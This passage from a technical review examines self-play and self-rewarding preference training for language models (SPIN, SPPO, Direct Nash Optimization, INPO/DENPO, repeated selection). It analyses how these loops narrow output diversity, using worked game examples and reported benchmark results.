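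The training data also limit how much variety in answers SPIN can preserve. A training set typically has one answer per prompt, so the model can learn the range of good answers only by generalising across prompts. The answers that Chen and colleagues treat as human came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the range of those models' answers.

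In the main experiment, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on a 200,000-dialogue subset of UltraChat, and they reused 50,000 prompts from that subset. Over four rounds, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains approached zero. Two more passes of ordinary supervised training over the full subset added less than one point, so the model learned something from comparing the dataset's answers with its own that it did not learn from copying them. The theory predicts that gains will level off once the model matches its data, but training can stall for other reasons, and a benchmark average can't distinguish between these causes.

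A fixed target also limits how much the model can improve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran SPIN in *Direct Nash Optimization* with GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the target. Three rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 6.99% to 16.13%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 44.8%. Their own method, which let a judge pick the better answer, reached a win rate of 24.97%. By its last round, the model's own answer had beaten GPT-4-Turbo's in 64% of the new training pairs, and SPIN would have marked those answers as rejected.

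### Preferences as a game

Nash methods drop the fixed target. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The payoffs always sum to one. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy π* that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Because both players face the same game, π* wins at least half the time against every opponent.

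Self-play methods use a game because preferences can form cycles. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, point out that a group's preferences may be cyclic even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, best first, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, since it would need A's reward to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's.

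In these methods the policy plays against itself, but a separate model usually judges its responses. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, the judge is a model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) present SPPO and use PairRM as the judge, a 0.4-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Rosset and colleagues use GPT-4-Turbo. INPO, a simpler method, updates the policy directly from preference pairs, and Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. Good results from these methods are therefore evidence for training a model on its own responses, but not for letting it judge them.

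The choice of judge also determines whether preferences can be cyclic. PairRM compares responses two at a time, so its preferences can form cycles. A reward model gives each response a single number, and in Rosset and colleagues' experiments GPT-4-Turbo gave each response a score out of six. Such scores always produce a consistent ranking, so the policy is never trained on the cyclic preferences that motivate the Nash approach.

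### Two games with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A policy that writes each response one third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons whatever the opponent does. For example, an opponent that always writes A wins 50% against A, 70% against B and 30% against C, an average of 50%. Any other mixture loses more than half its comparisons to some opponent. If a policy writes A 40% of the time and the others 30% each, an opponent that always writes C beats it 52% of the time. The equilibrium policy therefore writes each response one third of the time.

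Now suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B and C are evenly matched. Any policy that sometimes writes B or C loses more than half the time to one that always writes A. The equilibrium therefore puts all its probability on A, even though B and C each win 40% of their comparisons with it.

The same reasoning applies to any number of responses. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, a response that beats every other more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner. If there is one, the equilibrium puts all the probability on it, because it beats any policy that ever writes something else. If every response loses to at least one other, a policy that always writes the same response can be beaten, so the equilibrium must be a mixture. Hosseini and colleagues cite work connecting such mixtures to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose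 among the candidates at random.

A response that beats each of the others more than half the time, called a Condorcet winner, gets all the probability at equilibrium, whether it wins 51% or 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is always a Condorcet winner, so replacing reward maximisation with a game would not preserve any more variety.

A mixed equilibrium can be narrow too. If the cyclic game has a fourth response D that loses to each of A, B and C 60% of the time, the equilibrium assigns D zero probability.

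If A has a paraphrase that the judge rates equally good in every comparison, any split of probability between the two is an equilibrium, so the policy need not drop either. But if the judge consistently prefers one wording, even slightly, the equilibrium policy drops the other.

Some Nash methods add a KL penalty towards a reference model, which softens the result. The equilibrium then satisfies

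π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π*|x) / β )

In the game where A wins, A's win rate against any policy is exactly 0.1 higher than B's or C's. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the equilibrium with a β of 0.1 gives A a probability of 58% and the others 21% each. With a β of 0.01, A's probability is 99.99%. Nan and colleagues used values of 0.0025 or lower in their experiments. At those values, the penalty would hardly change the equilibrium of this game. In the cyclic game with the same reference model, each response has an equilibrium probability of one third for any β.

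How much spread a Nash method should preserve therefore depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. Wu and colleagues cite indirect evidence for cycles. Amos Tversky's 1969 psychological study found inconsistent human choices, and Munos and colleagues found that a model which compares responses directly predicts preferences better than a Bradley–Terry reward model. Neither finding shows that cycles are common among one language model's responses to the same prompt.

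### SPPO: turning win rates into updates

SPPO approaches the equilibrium with an old algorithm for solving games, in which each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t|x) )

P(y ≻ π_t|x) is how often response y beats a response drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size. Responses that win more often than others gain probability.

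No one can apply this formula directly to a language model, because it would mean adjusting the probability of every possible response. Wu and colleagues turn it into a regression problem. Taking logarithms shows that log(π_{t+1}/π_t) should equal η times the win rate, minus a normalising constant. They approximate the constant as η/2 and train the policy to minimise

L = E[ ( log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t|x) − ½) )² ]

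where P̂ is an estimate of the win rate from a few samples. A response that wins 70% of the time has a target of +0.2η, one that wins 40% has a target of −0.1η, and one that wins exactly half has a target of zero.

Unlike DPO, SPPO gives each response its own target, so it cannot fit the data by making both responses less likely. It also leaves the probability of an average response unchanged, even if the judge labelled it as chosen.

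The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and ran for three rounds, with about 20,000 new prompts in each. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, PairRM compared all five, and training used the best and the worst. Wu and colleagues also ran DPO and identity preference optimisation (a variant of DPO with a squared loss) using the same judge and prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

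| Loss | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Identity preference optimisation | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the same measure from 22.92% to 38.77% in three rounds, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,066 characters. Training did not use GPT-4.

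The advantage over DPO is less certain. Another group's three-round DPO model, built from the same base model with the same judge, reached 26.39%, about four points more than the DPO run in the table. Tuning may therefore account for much of that advantage. Gains on other tests were smaller. The Mistral model's average on six standard benchmarks rose from 65.74 to 66.75 by the second round, then fell to 66.40 in the third.

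PairRM gave a different ranking, placing the third-round model trained with identity preference optimisation above the third-round SPPO model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers, which training with the other loss had exploited. The judge's preferences define the equilibrium, so a policy that no opponent can beat when PairRM is the judge may still lose often when people or GPT-4 judge it.

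The experiment also gives indirect evidence of how much variety remained. Wu and colleagues had each model write 16 answers to every test prompt and used PairRM to pick the best. If a model had collapsed to one answer, this would not have raised its win rate. Picking the best of 16 raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points before training and by 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after the three rounds. The answers still differed in ways that affected GPT-4's verdict, although somewhat less than at the start. This comparison would not detect a loss of equally good alternatives.

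### Direct Nash Optimization: a stronger judge

Rosset and colleagues start from the same game but fit the update by comparing pairs of responses. In practice, their algorithm is a form of repeated DPO. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo scores them along with an answer of its own. Only responses scoring 5 or 6 out of 6 can be chosen, and the rejected response must score at least two points lower, or one if the policy wrote the chosen response.

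The starting model was Orca-2.5, which has 7 billion parameters. Three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each raised its length-controlled win rate from 10.76% to 22.59%. A larger run, one of the longer ones in the literature, used about 100,000 prompts in each of six rounds and reached 33.05%. In that run, the length-controlled win rate fell to 8.96% after the first round, when average answer length jumped from 1,174 to 2,795 characters. The win rate then rose in every later round. Scores on MT-Bench peaked at 7.42 in the second round and ended at 6.97, close to the starting value of 6.88.

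Rosset and colleagues describe the overall gain as 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. With length controlled at both points, the gain is 22 points.

For this result, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the teacher answers, chose the training pairs, supplied the baseline answers for AlpacaEval, and judged the comparisons. A policy trained to match its preferences has an advantage on such a test that may not carry over to human readers. The GSM8K score fell from 63.5% to 54.2% in the three-round run, which suggests that the gains were partly specific to chat, although the average over six benchmarks rose slightly.

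### The average of all rounds and the last one

SPPO's main theorem bounds how far the average of the policies from all rounds is from equilibrium. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Nobody uses this average policy, which would require a developer to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each response. Rosset and colleagues, whose method has the same kind of guarantee, call this unrealistic and recommend deploying the model from whichever round does best on validation data.

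The policy from the last round can behave quite differently from the average policy. In the cyclic game, suppose the policy starts with 40% on A and 30% each on B and C, and every update follows the SPPO formula exactly with η = 5.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| 8 | 22% | 54% | 24% |
| 13 | 67% | 12% | 21% |
| 17 | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Average of all 18 policies | 36% | 28% | 36% |

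C gains first because it beats A, then B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. Each swing is larger than the one before. The average policy stays near one third on each response, as the theorem guarantees, while the latest policy moves towards producing a single response. A smaller step size slows this drift but does not reverse it. In this game, no exact update reduces the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy.

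Repeated wins over the previous round's policy do not establish that a policy is getting better overall. An exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time, which Rosset and colleagues describe as monotonic improvement. The cyclic game satisfies that condition in every round and still moves away from equilibrium. Its round 17 policy beats the round 13 policy in 58% of comparisons, but beats the round 8 policy in only 46%.

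In the game where A beats both alternatives, the last round's policy does converge, and faster than the average of all the policies so far. Starting from equal shares with η = 5, it puts 99% on A after ten rounds, while the average puts only 77% there. The last policy is narrower than the average in both games, here because it has nearly reached a peaked equilibrium and in the other game because it has overshot a mixed one.

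Real training runs differ greatly from both the theorem and these examples. With only three possible responses and three rounds, the textbook bound for this algorithm guarantees only that no opponent beats the average policy more than 93% of the time, and the bound weakens as the number of responses grows. Wu and colleagues also set η to 1,000, so the target for a response with a 70% win rate is to multiply its probability by e^200. Training never gets near this target, which for many responses would require a probability above one. Their experiment shows that moving in the direction of the formula improves a model over three rounds, but it does not test where the process would end.

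### Making the last round converge

Nash learning from human feedback addresses the problem by having the policy play each step against a blend of itself and a fixed reference model. The policy from the last round then converges, but to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty rather than that of the original game.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that this equilibrium does not reflect people's true preferences, since the penalty pulls it towards the reference model. Their method works in two stages that repeat:

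1. The policy plays the game with a KL penalty towards a fixed policy, called the magnet, until it settles.
2. The settled policy becomes the new magnet, and the game starts again.

Within a stage, each update divides the remaining distance to that stage's equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα, where η is the step size and α is the strength of the penalty. This is much faster than the 1/√T rate for the average. Across stages, the magnet moves strictly closer to the original game's equilibrium until it reaches it. Wang and colleagues use Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, to illustrate how standard reinforcement learning methods can converge poorly in their last round.

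In the cyclic game, this removes the drift towards extremes. With α = 0.2, each stage shrinks a small departure from equal shares by about 13%. But in the game where A beats the others, moving the magnet removes the only thing preserving B and C. With α = 0.1 and equal shares at the start, A's share rises to 58% after one stage, 79% after two, 91% after three and 99% after five. Because the method makes the last round reach the original equilibrium, the policy collapses more reliably when that equilibrium is a single response.

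Wang and colleagues want to remove the pull towards the reference model, but that pull also protects against narrowing. Regularised self-play methods such as RSPO keep a fixed anchor, which makes the equilibrium less exact but preserves a wider range of responses. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the responses that lose 60% of comparisons are worth keeping.

Hosseini and colleagues instead avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their method draws N responses to a prompt from the original model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and calculates the equilibrium over those N responses. It then samples one using the equilibrium's probabilities. In a self-play version, the algorithm runs many rounds on the same N responses and returns the average policy, which is easy to compute because each policy is only N numbers. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, so narrowing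 cannot build up.

The accompanying guarantee is weaker for a language model than it looks. The bound grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of coverage, which by definition equals one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. This measure is extremely large for answers longer than a few words.

### Responses the policy never tries

Both the average policy across rounds and the last round's policy depend on which responses the judge compares. In self-play, a policy mostly samples responses that are already likely under it. If a better response has a probability of one in a million, a few samples per prompt will almost never include it, and unless it is sampled and compared, training can't directly raise its probability.

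Nan and colleagues show that this can make INPO fail. They construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs to approach equilibrium grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With β = 0.01, their formula implies that a run with nine billion samples would still have at least a 50% chance of never coming within a fixed distance of equilibrium. The game is a worst case built for the proof, and real prompts may be much easier. But the result shows that drawing fresh responses from the latest policy in every round does not by itself guarantee enough exploration.

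Their remedy, ENPO, makes two changes. First, it adds a loss term that rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which keeps it close to the previous round's policy. Second, it adds another policy, the explorer, which samples responses that the data so far give the least information about. These are the responses where the current policy could still disagree most with some alternative, relative to how tightly earlier comparisons limit that disagreement. With both changes, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially. The explorer takes too much compute to calculate exactly for a language model, so the practical version, DENPO, approximates it.

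Nan and colleagues compared DENPO with INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round and three training runs for each setting. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 28.61% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Step size, relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.81% | 44.29% |
| 2 | 44.15% | 45.54% |
| 4 | 39.61% | 47.48% |
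| 8 | 26.77% | 47.93% |

At the default step size, DENPO was slightly behind INPO on this measure and on the three others reported. It did better than INPO at larger step sizes, where INPO deteriorated until it was worse than the untrained starting point. With each method at its best setting, the difference was 2.1 points, and individual runs varied by about 1.5 points for DENPO and 0.5 for INPO.

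The results support DENPO's combination of a stabilising term and an explorer more clearly than they support exploration itself, because the stabilising term alone would be expected to provide resistance to large steps. All four measures also assess the quality of chat responses. A wider search during training could produce a more varied policy, or it could find a Condorcet winner that ordinary sampling would have missed, and the policy could then concentrate on it.

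## The case that repetition concentrates the output distribution

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* links the loss of diversity in self-improving systems to errors in selection and the reuse of generated data. Repeated training can also narrow a model's output when the judge makes no mistakes, because each round of selection by an unchanging standard multiplies the advantage of the responses that score higher under it. If the standard is the model's own confidence, the narrowing speeds up, and the response that was most likely at the start wins, whether or not it is correct. Both results come from idealised mathematics, so how well they apply to real preference loops depends on how closely those loops match the assumptions.

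### Repeated selection with a fixed reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the case of a fixed reward. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, shows users four images for each prompt, and the ones that users choose to enlarge have ended up in JourneyDB, a dataset that can train later models. A round in their analysis has three steps:

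1. The current model, p_t, produces K outputs.
2. A judge picks one of them, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The next model trains only on the picked outputs, by maximum likelihood, which means making those outputs as probable as possible.

If the model has unlimited capacity and the number of picks is unlimited, the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. Each output's new probability is its old probability times a factor:

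p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · E[ K·e^{r(y)} / ( e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y₁)} + … + e^{r(y_{K−1})} ) ]

The average runs over K − 1 competing outputs drawn from p_t. With K = 2, the factor is twice the output's win rate against the current model, so an output that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes 1.2 times as likely. The factor never exceeds K, so a small K limits how much one round can raise an output's probability.

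The formula becomes simpler when K is large. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K leaves e^{r(y)} divided by the average of e^r among the K outputs. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches its expected value under the current model, which gives

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · e^{r(y)} / E[e^r]

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A starts at 50% with a reward of 0, B at 30% with a reward of 0.5, and C at 20% with a reward of 1. Each round multiplies A's weight by 1, B's by 1.65 and C's by 2.72, then rescales the weights to sum to one. After five rounds, the weights before rescaling are 0.5, 0.3 × e^2.5 = 3.65 and 0.2 × e^5 = 29.7, so the probabilities are 1.5%, 10.8% and 87.7%. With K = 2, the distribution would shift toward C more slowly, reaching 13%, 30% and 57% after five rounds.

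In this example, with large K, entropy rises from 1.49 bits to 1.58 after the first round because C is catching up with the other two. It then falls to 1.45 after two rounds, 0.60 after five and 0.08 after ten. An experiment that stopped after one round could therefore show a gain in diversity, even though later rounds lead to collapse.

Selection can only improve the model while responses differ in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^r rises in each round by at least

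(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^{r*}

where Var(e^r) is the variance under the current model and r* is the highest reward available. In the large-K example, the expected value cannot exceed 2.72. It rises by 0.28 in the first round but only by 0.06 in the sixth. The variance eventually shrinks to zero and the gains shrink with it, so the loop stops improving because it has used up the differences that made improvement possible.

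### Repetition weakens the KL penalty

Applying the large-K update t times multiplies each response's starting probability by e^{tr}:

p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) · e^{t·r(y)}

The KL-regularised objective used in RLHF has an optimum proportional to π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/β}. This optimum is identical to the distribution after t rounds of selection if the reference model is p_0 and β = 1/t. Five rounds therefore give the same result as one exact optimisation with β = 0.2, and 100 rounds the same as β = 0.01. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, since training on selected outputs by maximum likelihood looks different from maximising a reward with a KL penalty.

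The same reasoning applies to preference loops that replace the reference model every round. If each round fully optimises a fixed reward with KL weight β against the previous round's model, t rounds are equivalent to one round with weight β/t. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would match a single round at β = 0.033. If the reference model stayed fixed, every round would have the same optimum, so further rounds would change nothing.

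With a fixed reward, one round of ordinary preference training with a weaker penalty can reach any distribution that repetition can, so the narrowing is not unique to the loop. But repetition effectively weakens the penalty, so a developer who keeps β at a cautious value may still end up with a model far from the starting one.

### Which responses survive

In the limit, all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward, provided the starting model gave them some probability. Ferbach and colleagues also show that these responses keep their starting proportions. The factor in each update depends only on a response's reward, so the probabilities of responses with equal rewards grow or shrink by the same proportion. Suppose C is two wordings with the same reward, one starting at 15% and the other at 5%. After five rounds they have 65.8% and 21.9%, still a ratio of three to one.

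The distribution can therefore concentrate on the highest reward without concentrating on a single response. If a thousand poems all earned exactly the top reward, all of them would remain in their original proportions. The tie has to be exact, because a reward gap of g multiplies the odds between two responses by e^{gt} over t rounds. A gap of 0.01 shifts the odds by 5% in five rounds and by a factor of 2.7 in 100. In a loop that applies a KL weight of 0.1 in each round, the same gap would shift the odds by 65% in five rounds and by a factor of about 22,000 in 100.

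The amount of variety that can survive thus depends partly on how finely the judge scores. A judge that gives whole-number scores out of five produces many ties, and in the ideal case all responses with a five would keep their shares relative to one another. Finer scores make responses easier to rank, but they also make ties rarer, as when Yuan and colleagues average several scores. Rewards computed from probabilities, such as the "Yes" probability that Garg and colleagues use, almost never tie, so a loop that used them would usually end with one response.

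Ferbach and colleagues experimented on toy data and small images, not language models. Their main experiments started with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and was trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the generator collapsed to planes after ten rounds.

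In a further run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward does not explicitly favour any class, but the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven because the classifier's confidence varied between classes. A reward can therefore reduce variety in a feature of the output that its designers did not intend it to measure. These runs used only selected images, and Ferbach and colleagues treat loops that mix in real data separately.

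### When the model's own probability is the reward

A fixed reward can favour a response that the model rarely writes, as it does with C. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop where this cannot happen, because the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

The model that supplies the reward changes with every update. The paper's notation is inconsistent, since its objective multiplies the KL term by 1/β while its loss and main proof treat β as the weight on that term. Here τ is the weight on the KL term, so a smaller τ means a weaker penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

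π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( log π_t(y) / τ ) = π_t(y)^{1 + 1/τ}

Each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. The exponents multiply across rounds, so after t rounds the total exponent is (1 + 1/τ)^t. With τ = 1, it doubles each round and reaches 32 after five.

The table tracks the three responses under three rewards: the fixed reward from the earlier example, the log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and the log-probability under the current model. All three loops use a KL weight of 1 and replace the reference model every round. Each cell gives the percentages for A, B and C.

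| Round | Fixed reward | Frozen model's log-probability | Current model's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 1 | 32.5 / 32.2 / 35.3 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
| 2 | 17.9 / 29.2 / 52.9 | 78.1 / 16.9 / 5.0 | 86.6 / 11.2 / 2.2 |
| 3 | 8.5 / 22.9 / 68.5 | 86.6 / 11.2 / 2.2 | 98.3 / 1.7 / 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 / 10.8 / 87.7 | 95.2 / 4.4 / 0.4 | over 99.9999 / under 0.0001 / under 0.0001 |

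With a frozen judge, the exponent grows by one each round and reaches 6 after five rounds. If each new model becomes the judge for the next round, the exponent reaches 32. The additional narrowing occurs because each new model is more confident than the last, so its reward differences are larger and the next update is stronger.

The update does not depend on which response is correct. If A is correct, three rounds with the current model as judge raise pass@1 from 50% to 98%. If C is correct, the same rounds lower pass@1 from 20% to less than 0.1% and pass@10 from 89% to less than 1%.

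Some rewards based on a model's own probabilities do not accelerate in this way. DICE's implicit reward is proportional to log(π_t/π_{t−1}), which measures how much the latest round changed a response's probability. If β is constant and each round's reference model is the previous policy, the exact update multiplies each response's probability by the same factor as the round before, apart from rescaling. In this ideal case, the loop keeps reapplying the preference it learned from outside data in its first DPO stage, and the exponent grows linearly, as it would with a fixed reward.

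### A theorem that counts concentration as success

The main results in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concern a quantity called the policy condition number:

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y*_t(x) | x) ]

Here y*_t(x) is the model's most likely response to prompt x, and the average is over prompts. In the three-response example, κ starts at 1/0.5 = 2. Its minimum is 1, reached when the model puts all its probability on one response to each prompt. It can be very large for long responses. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, κ is about 38,000. The paper describes a model with a high κ as ill-conditioned for self-rewarding.

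The first result limits what a single round can do. It states that, for some hard problem, any algorithm that uses n samples will fail on at least roughly this share of prompts:

√( κ_0 · log|Π| / n )

where κ_0 is the starting model's condition number and |Π| is the number of candidate models. Failure means that the new model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. Ignoring constants and logarithmic corrections, a κ_0 of 100, a log|Π| of 10 and 100,000 samples would give a failure rate of 10%. One round is therefore unreliable if the starting model spreads its probability widely and the number of samples is small.

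The second result covers T rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^{(T−1)/2} ]

The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the next most likely one. The part that contains κ_0 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model and describes this as a safeguard against model collapse.

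The bound gives little support to the claim about poor starting models. Because c covers the starting model as well as later ones, κ_0 is at most 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and moving from one round to infinitely many improves the bound by at most a factor of two.

A more basic problem is that the theorem counts a prompt as a success when nearly all the probability is on one response, even if that response is incorrect and was unlikely under the starting model. A model that gave every prompt the same one-word answer would have a failure rate of zero and the lowest possible κ. The theorem therefore guarantees what other researchers call distributional collapse. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an outside preference, but no term in the bound measures whether the model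 later fits one.

The theorem also requires a very weak KL penalty: τ must be at most a constant times 1/√n. With 10,000 samples and a constant of 1, τ would be at most 0.01, and at τ = 0.01 one exact update would raise every probability to the power of 101. In the three-response example, one such update would leave B and C with almost no probability. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

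### Why sharpening can still help

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a better account of why this kind of concentration, which it calls sharpening, might be useful. A model cannot gain new information by training on its own output, but it may have knowledge that is hard to use. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one can be computationally intractable. Sharpening does some of this search during training, so that the model can produce that response directly.

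Suppose a model begins its answer with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. After "yes" it gives one of three explanations with equal probability, but after "no" it always gives the same one. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "yes" and produces a full response whose probability is 20%. The most likely full response starts with "no" and has a probability of 40%. If a response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always produces it, which is why the threshold is one half.

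The example also shows that the most likely response may not contain the most likely answer. A majority vote would choose "yes", while sharpening on full responses would choose "no". Sharpening can therefore reject a correct answer because its probability is divided among many different explanations.

Huang and colleagues define a sharpened model as one that puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the starting model's most likely response, for all but a small share of prompts. This measures success against the starting model, unlike the definition in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their own lower bound on the number of samples also depends on the probability the starting model gives its most likely response. They prove results for single-round training, both with fine-tuning on the most likely of several samples and with a method similar to DPO.

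Their experiments suggest that likelihood is often a useful guide to correctness. For seven models and six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, they drew 50 responses to each prompt and kept the most likely one. In every combination of model and task they examined, this was more accurate than taking a single random response, and correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Keeping the most likely response did not always beat greedy decoding.

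The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the responses they had kept. Compared with the original model under greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on the logic dataset ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, though results varied widely between runs. These are favourable cases, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and dataset that had already done well without training and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

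Choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. On tasks where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did poorly, its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were right. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely responses were often short and left out useful reasoning. Each token lowers a response's probability, so a likelihood reward tends to favour short responses, whereas prompted judges tend to favour long ones. Dividing the log-probability by length generally produced larger gains, as did majority voting.

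In the same experiments, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. Full sharpening would remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts, because it puts all the probability for each prompt on one response. Pass@1 and pass@50 would then both equal the share of prompts on which that response is correct. Sharpening therefore raises pass@1 if the most likely response is correct more often than a random sample, but it can still reduce the number of problems the model can solve in 50 attempts.

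The results of self-consistency preference optimisation fit this account, since its second round of training made single answers more accurate but did not improve the majority vote.

### How closely real loops match the theory

The exact updates assume unlimited samples. With a limited number, chance removes some responses, so even equally rewarded responses don't keep their relative shares. A loop, including one that uses self-play, may also never sample the best response. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a distribution stops changing whenever all its outputs have the same reward, whatever that reward is. A loop that loses the best response can therefore settle permanently on a worse one.

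Deliberate exploration reduces this problem in theory. Huang and colleagues show that an algorithm with an exploration bonus can find the most likely response even when the starting model rarely produces it, if the set of candidate models has enough structure. But the target is still a single response per prompt, unless several are tied for most likely.

Limits on the model can slow this concentration. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* applies its theorem to linear softmax models, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. The overall size of the weights is capped. Raising every probability to a power has the same effect as multiplying the weights by that power. With τ = 1 the weights double each round, so if the cap is ten times their starting size, the model can follow the exact update for only three rounds. After that, the assumption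 that the model can represent each round's optimum no longer holds. The paper describes extending its guarantees to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as an open problem.

The theory of fixed rewards also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one can change responses to many others. Sharing weights could preserve some variety, because the model cannot fit every prompt's optimum exactly, but it could also spread a favoured phrase or format to prompts where the judge never preferred it.

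DPO also departs from the fixed-reward formula because self-rewarding loops always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. If the judge instead chose at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's exact solution would be the KL-regularised optimum for that reward. But if A beats B in every pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios grows, and it never reaches a minimum. An exact solution would give B zero probability after one round, so the fixed-reward formula understates the pressure to narrow. Real training stops long before then, so the number of steps and the learning rate may matter as much as β.

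Huang and colleagues and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyse methods that avoid this problem by using a squared loss to fit the size of the reward difference. Their guarantees therefore do not carry over directly to the DPO loss used in most self-rewarding experiments. DPO can also make both responses in a pair less likely, which the exact updates do not account for.

The most important difference is the reward. A prompted judge, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used, can give a high score to a response that the policy rarely writes. The judge can therefore move the policy away from the response it was initially most likely to write, which a log-probability reward cannot do. Huang and colleagues note that their framework could include such judges by treating the score as the reward, but they did not test one.

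If a prompted judge's scores stay roughly the same from round to round, the fixed-reward theory fits better, and the exponent grows linearly. If the judge increasingly prefers what the updated policy tends to write, the loop moves towards the log-probability case, and the output distribution narrows faster. Yuan and colleagues measured a small change in the judge's agreement with people, which is compatible with a stable standard, but the agreement rate can stay similar even if the judge starts preferring different responses.

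### Loops whose outside signal disappears

A broader claim comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, who argues that collapse is inevitable when a model comes to depend on its own output. In his analysis, a share α_t of the training data in round t is real, and the current model generates the rest:

P′_t = α_t · P + (1 − α_t) · Q_t

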